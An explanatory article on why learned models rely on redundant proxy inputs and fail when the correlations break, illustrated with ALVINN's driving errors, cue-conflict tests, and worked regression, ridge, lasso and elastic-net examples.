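# How learned models exploit redundant inputs, and why they fail when the redundancy breaks

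## What redundant inputs are and how a redundancy can break

Machine-learning models often receive several inputs that carry the same information. A model that predicts loan defaults may receive a credit score, an income and a history of late payments, which tend to be correlated, and the photographs given to a model that recognises cows usually show grass too. Such a model can do well in training by relying on one of these inputs and nearly ignoring the rest. It keeps doing well while the inputs stay related in the same way, but when the relation changes it can fail badly, even though the information it needs is still among its inputs. Researchers in statistics, computer vision and language processing have studied parts of this problem under different names, including collinearity, shortcut learning and weight undertraining.

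Dean Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* describes an early case, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that he built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a van from camera images. While a person drove, the network received the current image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and produced a steering direction. The training procedure then adjusted the network slightly to bring its direction closer to the person's. About four minutes of driving were enough to train it.

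One of the roads was a poorly defined dirt track with a distinct ditch along its right side. The network learned to drive it in one direction without trouble, but in the opposite direction it swerved from side to side. When Pomerleau examined the network's internal detectors, he found that it detected the road itself only weakly and depended heavily on the position of the ditch, which was on the left on the return trip. The weak road detectors kept the van on the road but could not hold it steady. Pomerleau (1992) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, that a network trained in one direction on a paved bicycle path also drove the other way, at up to 10 miles per hour, so the change of direction alone did not cause the swerving.

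An *input*, or feature, is one measured attribute that a model receives. On the dirt road, ALVINN's raw inputs were pixel values, but the ditch and the road edges can count as inputs too, since the network extracted them from the pixels. The *label* is the answer the model should learn to give, here the driver's steering direction, and the *training data* are the images paired with their labels. A *weight* is the number by which a linear model multiplies an input before adding up the results. A neural network has layers of weights, and no single weight corresponds to the ditch, so *reliance* on an input is a clearer term for networks. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, as on the return trip.

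The road edges were the *core input*, the one whose relation to the label should hold wherever the van drives. The ditch was a *proxy*, which predicted the steering direction only because it ran alongside the road. A proxy becomes a *shortcut* when a model relies on it in place of the core input. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) instead use "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They concede that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The ditch would have been good enough for a van that only ever drove that track in one direction, so calling an input core is a judgement about where people will use the model, and it can't be read off the training data.

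### Redundant, irrelevant and duplicate inputs

An input is *redundant* when the other inputs in the training data predict it completely or almost completely. For linear relations, the usual measure is R², the share of the input's variance explained by a regression on the other inputs. An R² near 1 means the input is redundant. A redundant input differs from an *irrelevant* one, which carries no information about the label.

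Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum, in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, built an artificial data set in which a number, α, controls how redundant one input is. Ten independent inputs, each with variance 1, jointly set the probability of a yes-or-no label. An eleventh input equals α times the sum of the ten, plus random noise with variance 0.04. At α = 0, the eleventh input is pure noise and irrelevant to the label. At α = 1, the sum contributes a variance of 10 and the noise only 0.04, so the ten inputs explain about 99.6% of the eleventh's variance (R² ≈ 0.996). The eleventh input is then almost wholly redundant, and it is also the most informative single input.

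A *duplicate* is an exact copy, such as one thermometer reading stored in two columns. The columns cannot differ unless something damages or deletes one of them. The ditch and the road edge were separate things that happened to run in parallel, and a change in circumstances can make such things diverge even when the data has no faults.

Work on feature selection, the practice of cutting a data set down to a small informative set of inputs, similarly distinguishes irrelevant inputs from redundant ones. *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy* (Yu and Liu, 2004) argues that relevance alone is not enough to select inputs efficiently, and adds a separate analysis of redundancy. The usual reason for dropping a redundant input is that it adds no relevant information (*Predictable Features Elimination*, 2021). This is true only while the inputs stay correlated. If the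 correlation breaks after training, the model may need an input that added nothing during training.

### Three ways a redundancy breaks

A redundancy breaks when one input can no longer be predicted from the others as before. The input may go missing, become corrupted, or lose its relation to the others, or that relation may reverse. A model with two weights shows how much error each break causes. Let the label y equal a core input x₁, and let a proxy x₂ equal x₁ throughout the training data, with every variable scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Any two weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to 1 then predict the label perfectly. After a break, the error depends only on the kind of break and on w₂, the weight on the proxy.

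| Break | What happens to x₂ | Mean squared error | Error if w₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | stays at its average, 0 | w₂² | 0.81 |
| Unrelated | varies independently of x₁ | 2w₂² | 1.62 |
| Reversed | equals −x₁ | 4w₂² | 3.24 |

In the reversed case, for example, the prediction becomes (w₁ − w₂)x₁, which misses the label by 2w₂x₁. Always guessing the average label would give an error of 1. A model that relies heavily on the proxy therefore does slightly better than that guess when the proxy vanishes, and worse after either of the other two breaks. With equal weights of 0.5, the three errors would be 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

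A redundant input can be missing or corrupted. Sutton and colleagues tested the first case by training a logistic regression (the counterpart of linear regression for yes-or-no labels) on 1,000 examples from their artificial data, then removing the eleventh input at test time. The removal made no difference when α was small, but the model did much worse when α was large, even though the ten weak inputs still held the same information.

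ALVINN's training images contained a proxy of this kind that real camera images lacked. To show the network how to recover from mistakes, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software, as if the van stood elsewhere on the road. His first method of filling in the missing pixels at the border smeared the painted lines towards the edge of the image. The length of the smear correlated closely with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. On 100 real test images, this network was off by an average of 3.5 steering units out of 30, compared with 2.2 for a network trained with a more realistic fill.

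A corrupted input can do more harm than a missing one, because the model multiplies a wrong value by a large weight. Pomerleau found that on a highway, ALVINN steered largely by a dark triangle of grass in the upper left corner of the image, which was larger when the van was further left. Where a guardrail replaced the grass, that corner was bright instead of dark. The steering error on the 32 test images with a guardrail was more than double the average over the whole test set of 180, and the network would have driven off the road. Pomerleau noted that "because of redundancy in the image", a network that ignored the guardrail should still have been able to drive using the other features in view.

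A redundancy can break when one of the inputs becomes unrelated to the class. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could also have used shape or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, but it learned location. It did well on new pictures that kept the pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer went with the class, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing from shape or size.

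A redundancy can break by being **reversed**, as when the ditch moved from right to left, though ALVINN's road detectors softened that effect. Snow caused a starker reversal. Pomerleau's preprocessing made bluer pixels brighter, so a bare road appeared brighter than the ground beside it, but snow on that ground reversed the contrast. Networks trained only with snow or only without it could not drive in the other condition. A network trained on both kinds of image could drive in both conditions, which shows that the images held enough information to steer by with either contrast.

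### Too little reliance and too much

ALVINN relied too little on the road edges and too much on the ditch. In the two-weight model, each problem implies the other because the weights must sum to 1. A network has to form detectors before it can use them, so it can have one problem without the other. Painting out the ditch in every image on the return trip would have removed the misleading signal, but the van would still have had only weak road detectors to steer by.

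Sutton and colleagues use the term weight undertraining for the failure to learn a useful input's weight because a stronger input already accounts for the label, and they see the dirt road as an example. Pomerleau instead attributes the weak road detectors to the road being hard to distinguish from its surroundings, which led the network to rely on the ditch. The two explanations are compatible, but they predict different results for the same network trained on the same road with the ditch masked. Strong road detectors would have pointed to the ditch as the cause of the weakness, and weak ones to the faintness of the road.

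Feature selection can reduce a model's reliance on an attribute to zero before training begins. Suppose a lender leaves income out of a model that predicts loan defaults because the credit score and the other inputs imply it almost exactly. ALVINN's images did contain faint road edges, but this model has no income input, so if a recession cuts incomes before it changes the scores, no choice of weights will help.

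### The cue-conflict test

It is hard to tell whether a model has learned the core input or the proxy while the two agree, so we need to make them disagree. In the grid below, the rows show the steering direction indicated by the road edges, and the columns show the direction the ditch would indicate if it were still on the right.

| | Ditch position calls for left | Ditch position calls for right |
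|---|---|---|
| **Road edges call for left** | in the training data: steer left | no training data |
| **Road edges call for right** | no training data | in the training data: steer right |

The training examples all fall in the two cells where the inputs agree. A network that steers by the road edges and one that steers by the ditch give identical answers there, so the training data can't determine whether a network learns to use the edges, the ditch or some mixture of the two. The two networks give opposite answers in the empty cells, where the inputs disagree. A *cue-conflict test* checks a model's answers in such cells. "Cue" is the vision researchers' word for an input of this kind.

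Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, generalise the grid. In their training sets, each colour, for example, occurs with only one shape, so either cue predicts the label without error. They prove that every network that uses colour to classify all cells fits these data, as does every network that uses shape, and that no network does both. The network's design and the way it learns then determine which cue it uses. To find out which cue that is, they test the network on all combinations and score its answers twice, once with colour as the right answer and once with shape. With L colours and L shapes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/L for shape, or 50% in a two-by-two grid. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends much the same procedure, which requires test cases with a label for every cue of interest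 and so can't be used for a proxy that nobody has thought of.

In the best-known version, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs to generate images with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). Of the answers that matched one of the two objects, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 17.2% of those from VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network.

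Later work has disputed how much such figures show. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the textures in these images also carried colour and pieces of outline, so the test did not isolate texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that one cue is often much stronger than the other, and that many of the images are hard to recognise. In their tests, networks that could choose among all the labels they had learned named the shape in 4% of cases on average and the texture in 21%. The researchers also object to the score, which is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A rising score may mean that a network relies more on shape, or only that it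 has become worse at recognising texture.

The dirt road was an unbalanced test in the same sense, because the ditch was easy to see and the road was faint. It helps to measure each cue separately. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) includes test images in which object and texture conflict, images with the texture suppressed and images with the object suppressed. Accuracy with the texture suppressed indicates how well a network can use the object, the core input, alone. Its answers on the other two sets indicate how far it follows the texture, the proxy. The equivalent for ALVINN would have been three more runs along the track, one with the ditch on the wrong side, one with the ditch masked and one with the road edges blurred away.

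## How linear regression divides weight among correlated inputs

The training data in the two-weight model did not determine how much weight the proxy would get, but a fitting procedure still arrives at particular weights. For linear regression we can calculate them, and they depend mainly on how much noise each input contains and on which penalty, if any, the procedure puts on large weights.

### Least squares uses only what an input adds

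*Least squares*, the standard way to choose the weights of a linear regression, minimizes the sum of the squared differences between labels and predictions over the training examples. With a single input, the best weight is the covariance of the input and the label divided by the variance of the input. With several inputs, the best weights leave errors that are uncorrelated with every input. This condition gives one equation per input, and together these are called the *normal equations*. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) shows that they have exactly one solution as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others.

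Because the equations have to be solved together, it is hard to see from them where any one weight comes from. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem gives the same weight in two steps:

1. Regress the input on all the other inputs and keep what is left over, the part they do not predict.
2. Regress the label on that leftover alone.

The weight from step 2 equals the input's weight in the full regression. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that this is pure linear algebra, with no assumptions about how the data arose, and that statisticians have known it since 1907. The theorem also holds for a whole population, and we need that version to reason about unlimited data. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that the other inputs' influence must be removed from the input in step 1, but also removing it from the label doesn't change the weight.

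A data set of four borrowers is enough to show the procedure. Here x₁ is income, x₂ is a credit score, every column has mean 0, and the label is exactly 2x₁ + x₂.

| Borrower | x₁ | x₂ | Leftover of x₁ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.9 | −2 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| B | −1.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −3.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| D | 1.9 | 2 | −0.1 | 5.8 |

Regressing x₁ on x₂ gives a slope of 1, so the leftover is x₁ − x₂. The products of each leftover and its label sum to 0.2, and the squared leftovers sum to 0.1. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 2, the correct weight on x₁. A regression on x₁ alone would give 2.99, because the weight would also reflect the effect of the missing credit score.

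However, this estimate depends on the small part of x₁ that remains after step 1. The squares of x₁ add up to 10.1, while the squares of the remainder add up to only 0.1. If borrower B's label were −3.3 instead of −3.4, the weight on x₁ would fall from 2 to 1.8 and the weight on x₂ would rise from 1 to 1.19. The same change would move the weight in the regression on x₁ alone by only about 0.01. *Collinearity* (Sundberg, 2002) explains that, in general, what remains of an input after a regression on its near-duplicates varies so little that any influence it has on the label is hard to detect.

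### The variance inflation factor

Ding uses the theorem to derive how uncertain each weight is. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the label, and let R² measure, as before, how redundant an input is. The variance of the input's estimated weight is then

σ² / (sum of squared deviations of the input from its mean) × 1 / (1 − R²).

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance the weight would have if its input were the only one in the regression. The factor 1/(1 − R²) is the *variance inflation factor*. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 have an R² of 0.9801, so the factor is about 50 and the standard error of each weight is about seven times as large as it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. Estimating each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs would take about 50 times as many examples.

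In a linear regression on the artificial data of Sutton and colleagues at α = 1, the variance inflation factor would be 251 for the eleventh input and 26 for each of the ten original inputs. The original inputs are independent of one another, but each is nearly redundant once the eleventh is included, because subtracting the other nine from the eleventh leaves that input plus a little noise.

A common rule of thumb treats a variance inflation factor above 10 as a sign of trouble. *Overcoming the inconsistences of the variance inflation factor* (2020) argues that a weight can be precise despite a high factor if the sample is large or the label contains little noise. With a correlation of 0.99 and input and noise variances of 1, the standard error is about 0.22 with 1,000 examples and 0.022 with 100,000. Sundberg warns that new data from the same population will probably show the same collinearity.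 The factor therefore stays at about 50 as the sample grows, but the variance it multiplies falls.

Real data can be far more redundant than this. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from 81 inputs calculated from its chemical composition. One input, a weighted mean of the atomic radii, had a variance inflation factor of about 10,000, yet it had one of the largest weights. When they refitted the regression on 500 random samples of 810 materials each, the spread of many weights across samples was at least as large as their average values.

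### When least squares finds the right weights

Correlation among inputs makes their weights more uncertain but doesn't bias them. Sharma and colleagues set out the usual textbook conditions, which are that the label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an error, and that the error averages zero whatever values the inputs take. Under these conditions, the least-squares weights are right on average and approach the true values as the amount of data grows.

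Suppose that the label equals x₁, that a proxy x₂ correlates with x₁ at 0.99, and that both inputs have variance 1. The residual of x₂ after a regression on x₁ is uncorrelated with x₁, and therefore with the label, so x₂ gets a weight of 0. The residual of x₁ after a regression on x₂ has a variance of 0.0199 and a covariance with the label of 0.0199, so x₁ gets a weight of 1. Because the label contains no noise, a handful of examples would be enough to find these weights. A model with these weights would lose no accuracy if the correlation later broke, so redundancy does not always cause weight undertraining.

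As Sharma and colleagues point out, these conditions are idealised, and it is hard to know whether a real data set meets them. In their superconductor data, 16,200 materials were enough to make the weights fairly stable. But the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, which measure almost the same thing, received weights of opposite sign, although both correlate with the label in the same direction. The model predicted about equally well on training and test data (R² of 0.738 and 0.735), so overfitting does not explain the signs.

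The two-input formula shows how opposite signs arise. For inputs and a label with variance 1, let r be the correlation between the inputs, and R₁ and R₂ their correlations with the label. Then

w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) / (1 − r²) and w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁) / (1 − r²).

If R₁ = 0.6, R₂ = 0.5 and r = 0.95, the weights are 1.28 and −0.72. The second input is positively correlated with the label, but less than its correlation with the first input would imply, and the negative weight corrects for this. Such weights can be correct, but they make the prediction depend on a small difference between two similar inputs.

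### Example A: a noisy core input

Accurate measurement is the condition that fails most easily. Let t be a borrower's true income, scaled to variance 1, and let the label equal t. The model predicts t from only two noisy inputs. The core input x₁ is the income the borrower stated on a form, which equals t plus noise of variance 0.25. The proxy x₂ is a score that happened to track income closely in the training data, and equals t plus noise of variance 0.01. The two noises are independent of each other and of t.

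With unlimited data and no penalty, the normal equations are

1.25w₁ + w₂ = 1
w₁ + 1.01w₂ = 1

and the solution is w₁ = 4/105 ≈ 0.038 and w₂ = 100/105 ≈ 0.952. The weights are proportional to the inverse of each input's noise variance, 1/0.25 = 4 and 1/0.01 = 100. (The remaining 1 in the denominator comes from the variance of t.) On its own, x₁ would have a weight of 0.8.

The two-step procedure explains the drop. The leftover from regressing x₁ on x₂ has a variance of about 0.26. Of that, 0.25 is noise in the stated income, and only about 0.01 is information about t that the proxy lacks. This information makes up 3.8% of the leftover's variance, which equals the weight on x₁.

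More data can't correct this. If we write the label as x₁ plus an error, the error is the noise in x₁ with its sign reversed, so it is correlated with x₁ and violates the textbook condition that errors be uncorrelated with the inputs. The usual diagnostic, the variance inflation factor, wouldn't reveal the problem because it is only 4.8 here. The fit is already the best linear predictor of the training label from these two inputs. The core input would get the larger weight only if it contained less noise than the proxy, and if it contained no noise, its weight would be 1.

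Weight undertraining therefore occurs in Example A even with ample data and no regularisation. The same probably happens in many practical situations, since the quantity that matters is often harder to measure than something correlated with it.

### Exact duplicates

When one input is an exact copy of another, the leftover in step 1 is zero for both, so the theorem can't determine either weight. The normal equations have infinitely many solutions. If the label equals x₁ and x₂ is a copy of x₁, this is the two-weight model again, and any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly, even (5, −4).

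When two inputs are identical copies and any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit equally well, a common choice is the *minimum-norm* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Substituting w₂ = 1 − w₁ gives w₁² + (1 − w₁)², which is smallest at w₁ = 0.5, so each copy gets half the weight. With k copies, each gets 1/k. Any single copy then looks unimportant, even if the quantity they all record is the only predictor of the label.

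### Example B: ridge regression

*Ridge regression* penalises large weights by minimising the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where a larger λ gives a stronger penalty. For inputs with variance 1, this raises the coefficient of each input's own weight in the normal equations from 1 to 1 + λ.

Take the earlier case in which the label equals x₁ and the proxy x₂ correlates with it at 0.99, and let λ = 0.1. The equations become

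1.1w₁ + 0.99w₂ = 1
0.99w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 0.99

and their solution is w₁ ≈ 0.52 and w₂ ≈ 0.43, where the true weights are 1 and 0. The true weights would have no error but a penalty of 0.1. The ridge weights have an error of about 0.006 and a penalty of about 0.046, so their total is only about half as large.

Zou and Hastie (2005) show in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that ridge regression gives the same weights as least squares would if every correlation between inputs were divided by 1 + λ, and the resulting weights were then divided by 1 + λ. In example B, this lowers the correlation between the inputs from 0.99 to 0.9 but leaves the proxy's correlation with the label at 0.99. If x₁ alone determined the label, an input that had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ should also have a correlation of 0.9 with the label. Because the proxy's correlation with the label is higher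 than that, the proxy appears to carry information of its own, and ridge regression gives it weight.

The true weights (1, 0) are the sum of a part that the two inputs share, (0.5, 0.5), and a part that distinguishes the core input from the proxy, (0.5, −0.5). In the data, the sum of the inputs varies a lot and their difference hardly varies, so the same penalty shrinks the second part much more than the first. The fitted weights keep 95% of the shared part but only 9% of the other.

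A penalty of 0.1 is not extreme. In the two physics data sets that Sharma and colleagues studied most closely, training and test performance were nearly equal at penalties between about 0.01 and 0.1, and accuracy declined only at higher penalties. They also warn that the pattern of ridge weights can change drastically with the penalty while prediction quality hardly changes, so the usual practice of choosing λ by test performance does little to determine the weights.

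The distortion can be worth accepting when labels are noisy and data is limited. Ding's results imply that, under those conditions, a small enough penalty always brings the estimated weights closer to the true ones on average, because the fall in variance outweighs the bias. In example B, the penalty lowers a version of the variance inflation factor adapted to ridge regression from 50 to about 0.6. But the label in that example contains no noise, so the penalty only adds bias.

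Whether more data removes the bias depends on how the penalty is defined. Example B adds the penalty to the mean squared error, so the weights stay at 0.52 and 0.43 regardless of the amount of data. Ding adds it to the sum of squared errors, so a fixed penalty matters less as the data grow. A total penalty of 100 amounts to 0.1 per example with 1,000 examples and 0.001 with 100,000. At the larger size, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05.

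Ridge regression can also move weight towards the core input. In example A, a penalty of 0.1 raises the core input's weight from 0.04 to 0.22 and lowers the other input's weight from 0.95 to 0.70. The penalty makes the weights of correlated inputs more equal, and whether that is an improvement depends on which input started with too much weight.

The scale of the inputs also matters, because an input with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect and so incurs a smaller penalty. Ding notes that inputs are therefore conventionally scaled to the same variance first. In a linear version of the data of Sutton and colleagues at α = 1, the label is the sum of the ten independent inputs, and the eleventh input nearly equals the label. The true weights are 1 on each of the ten and 0 on the eleventh. Without rescaling, a ridge penalty of 0.1 gives weights of about 0.12 on each of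 the ten and 0.87 on the eleventh. With rescaling, the weights are about 0.49 on each of the ten and 0.47 on the eleventh, in the original units. One strong input can take most of the weight from ten weak ones because one weight is penalized less than ten of the same size.

### The lasso

The *lasso* minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, instead of their squares. Splitting a weight of 1 into two halves reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the sum of absolute values at 1, so the lasso penalty does not favour sharing the weight. For exact duplicates, Zou and Hastie prove that every division of the weight between the copies is equally good, provided the weights do not have opposite signs.

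When the copies are not exact, the lasso tends to keep one and set the weights of the others to zero. In example B, a penalty of 0.1 gives x₁ a weight of 0.9 and x₂ a weight of 0. This is the right choice, but it depends on x₁ having a slightly higher correlation with the label, 1 against 0.99. In example A, the core input has the lower correlation, and if we scale both inputs to variance 1, any penalty above about 0.08 removes it from the model.

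If two proxies are equally good, which one the model uses is a matter of chance. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, give what they believe is the first proof of this long-standing observation. In their set-up, the label depends on a hidden quantity and on a weaker input that the model receives directly. The model also receives two proxies, each equal to the hidden quantity plus a little noise, much as in example A. They start with a penalty large enough to make every weight zero, then lower it gradually. With high probability, one of the two proxies enters the model first, and the weaker input enters next. Each proxy is equally likely to be the one that enters first. The other enters later because, once the first is in the model, it has little correlation with what remains to be explained.

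The lasso can therefore select different inputs when refit on a new sample. With ten equally good proxies, each tends to appear in about a tenth of the fits. Faletto and Bien show that this misleads *stability selection*, a method that fits the lasso to many random subsamples and keeps the inputs the lasso selects most often. Each proxy gets only a share of the selections, so the method can rank all of them below inputs that are less useful for prediction.

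*A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) reports from earlier theoretical work that when an irrelevant input is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may be unable to tell them apart, however much data there is and whatever the penalty. This can happen even though the lasso correctly dropped the proxy in example B, because a proxy can stand in for several relevant inputs at once.

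In the linear version of the eleven-input data, after we scale the eleventh input to variance 1, a weight of about 3.2 on it predicts the label almost as well as a weight of 1 on each of the ten inputs that make up the label. The lasso penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, so even with unlimited data it puts all the weight on the eleventh input at any penalty above about 0.006. As the penalty falls below that, the ten inputs get weight too, and the weight on the eleventh shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

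### The elastic net and the grouping effect

Zou and Hastie designed the *elastic net* to select inputs as the lasso does, but without picking arbitrarily from a correlated group. It uses both penalties, λ₁ on the absolute weights and λ₂ on the squared weights, and then multiplies the weights by 1 + λ₂ to undo some of the shrinkage. The squared penalty gives highly correlated inputs nearly equal weights, which Zou and Hastie call the *grouping effect*, so these inputs tend to enter or leave the model together.

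Identical inputs get exactly equal weights. If their weights differed, replacing both with their average would leave every prediction unchanged and reduce the sum of squared weights, so the original weights could not have been the best ones. For inputs with a correlation of ρ and weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie prove that the difference between the weights before the final rescaling, relative to the size of the label, is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂. With ρ = 0.99, this limit is 0.14 for λ₂ = 1 but 1.4 for λ₂ = 0.1, which is too loose to guarantee much.

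Example B lists the weights each procedure assigns to the same two inputs. Every penalty in the table is 0.1, on the scales defined above for ridge and the lasso.

| Procedure | Weight on x₁ (core) | Weight on x₂ (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Lasso | 0.90 | 0 |
| Elastic net | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The elastic net gives almost the same weights as ridge here, and both are further from the true weights than the lasso's. Grouping helps when all members of a correlated group matter or when they are equally good measurements of one thing, but it hurts when one member is the core input and the others are only correlated with it. It isn't possible to tell which case applies from the training correlations alone.

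In Zou and Hastie's simulations, the elastic net mostly predicted better than the lasso, but not always better than ridge. One simulation had three groups of five nearly identical inputs, all relevant, and 25 noise inputs. The elastic net typically kept 16 inputs and the lasso 11, and the median prediction errors were 34.5 for the elastic net, 46.6 for the lasso and 64.5 for ridge. In another, 20 of 40 moderately correlated inputs mattered equally, and ridge did best with a median error of 39.5, against 56.6 for the elastic net and 65.0 for the lasso. The test data had the same correlations as the training data, so these results do not show which procedure would predict best if those correlations broke.

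## Why the error stays low until the correlations change

Developers usually test a model on data held back from training, where the inputs have the same correlations as in the training data. A model with very wrong weights can still do well on this test. A formula for the error that wrong weights cause shows why, and how large the error becomes once the correlations change.

### The excess-error formula

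Suppose that the label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and that every input has mean 0. Let d₁ be the learned weight on x₁ minus its true weight, and define d₂ and the rest in the same way. On any one example, the wrong weights shift the prediction by d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …. The average square of this shift is the *excess error*, the amount that the wrong weights add to the mean squared error on top of the noise. With two inputs, multiplying out the square gives

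excess error = d₁² var(x₁) + d₂² var(x₂) + 2d₁d₂ cov(x₁, x₂).

The general form of the error is d′Sd, where d is the column of weight differences, d′ is the same column written as a row, and S is the covariance matrix, the table of the inputs' variances and covariances. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) uses an expression of this form for ridge regression. S describes the data the model is used on, and the training data affect the error only through the weights.

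Only the last term of the two-input formula depends on the correlation. If a model relies too little on x₁ and too much on x₂, d₁ is negative and d₂ is positive. While the inputs have a strong positive correlation, the last term is negative and nearly cancels the other two. It disappears when the inputs become uncorrelated and adds to the error when the correlation becomes negative.

For two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of r, the formula is equivalent to

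excess error = (1 + r)/2 × (d₁ + d₂)² + (1 − r)/2 × (d₁ − d₂)².

At r = 0.99, the two coefficients are 0.995 and 0.005. An error in the sum of the weights adds 199 times as much to the training loss as an equal error in their difference, because x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal in the training data. With more inputs, training likewise keeps d′Sd small for the S of the training data, but d can still be large in any direction in which the inputs hardly varied.

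### Examples A and B after a break

In example B, the ridge weights were 0.52 and 0.43 where the true weights were 1 and 0, so d is (−0.48, 0.43). Its two components add up to only −0.05 but differ by 0.91. The excess error is 0.0064 at the training correlation of 0.99, 0.41 when the inputs are uncorrelated, and 0.82 when the correlation reverses to −0.99. The error changes linearly with the correlation. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplies it almost sevenfold, to 0.043, which is still small compared with the label's variance of 1.

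Example A needs one more step, because its label is the true income t, which the model never receives. In training, least squares found the best possible weights, 0.04 for the stated income x₁ and 0.95 for the score x₂. If x₂ keeps its variance but loses all relation to t, the best weights become 0.8 and 0, which still leave an error of 0.2 because the stated income is noisy. The trained weights differ from these new best weights by d = (−0.76, 0.95). The inputs now have variances of 1.25 and 1.01 and no covariance, so the excess error is 1.64 and the total is 1.84.

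| Model | Training conditions | x₂ unrelated | x₂ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, ridge | 0.0064 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| B, least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, least squares on both inputs | 0.0095 | 1.84 | 3.67 |
| A, x₁ alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always guessing the average label | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In example A, the model does 21 times better than x₁ alone in training. After the redundancy breaks, it does nine times worse than x₁ alone, and worse than a model that ignores its inputs.

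Researchers classify the two examples as different kinds of distribution shift. Example B is a *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but their relation to the label does not. Example A is what Nguyen and colleagues call *concept shift*, in which the relation between the inputs and the label changes. In example A, true income still had the same effect on the label, but the score no longer measured income. A shift can therefore look like a change in the rule being learned when the only change is that an input no longer measures what it used to.

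### Which failures more data cures

Least squares finds the right weights in example B because the label has no noise. With a noise variance of 1 and only 1,000 examples, the weights would be unstable. The excess error would average 0.002 under the training correlation and 0.10 if the inputs became uncorrelated. With 100,000 examples, the averages would be 0.00002 and 0.001. Losing the correlation would still multiply the excess error by 50, but it would be too small to matter, so more data fixes this failure.

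More data does not fix example A, whose figures already assume an unlimited amount, and it can even increase the error. With no data, ridge regression sets every weight to zero and has an error of 1, lower than the 1.84 it reaches with unlimited data and a vanishing penalty.

Nguyen and colleagues work out when more training data helps after the shift, for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a penalty tuned to training conditions. In one of their cases, some inputs keep their effect on the label after the shift while the others lose theirs entirely. More data then helps only if the inputs that keep their effect account for more than half of the total squared weight. When inputs differ in variance, the error after the shift can fall and then rise as the training set grows. A model needs more data to learn the effects of low-variance inputs, so if those effects change, a model trained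 on less data is less affected because it relies on them less.

The ridge weights in example B fall between these cases, since more data corrects them only if the penalty per example shrinks.

### The forecasters' rule

Economists have long held that collinearity does no harm to forecasts as long as it continues into the forecast period. Belsley (1984), in *Collinearity and forecasting*, calls this rule an "old saw" and adds to it. If collinearity has already damaged the estimates and is unlikely to continue, he says, forecasters should use prior information to improve the estimates, which should also improve the forecasts. His paper assembles diagnostics for judging whether the collinearity will continue and, if not, what kind of correction to make, with forecasts based on energy prices as the example.

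The algebra behind the rule appears in Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*. He considers a correctly specified regression with k inputs, T past observations and noise of variance σ². If the inputs keep behaving as before, the expected squared error of a forecast is about

σ²(1 + k/T).

The correlations do not appear in this expression, so even severe collinearity makes no difference. To see what happens when they change, Hendry replaces the inputs with uncorrelated combinations of them, like the sum and difference above. Let λᵢ be the variance of the i-th combination in the past and λᵢ* its variance in the forecast period. The expected squared error becomes

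σ²(1 + (1/T) × the sum of λᵢ*/λᵢ).

The combinations of inputs that varied least in the past have the smallest λᵢ, so a given change in their variance adds the most error. In Hendry's example, one variance rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The ratio of new to old variance is 100, which doubles the error variance when there are 100 observations. In the noisy version of example B, the variances go from 1.99 and 0.01 to 1 and 1. The ratios add up to 100.5, and dividing by the 1,000 observations gives the excess error of 0.10.

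Hendry concludes that dropping inputs could help in such conditions, but he warns that the argument is less clear for systems in which variables depend on one another's past values. In those systems, the collinearity can change only if at least one of their equations also changes.

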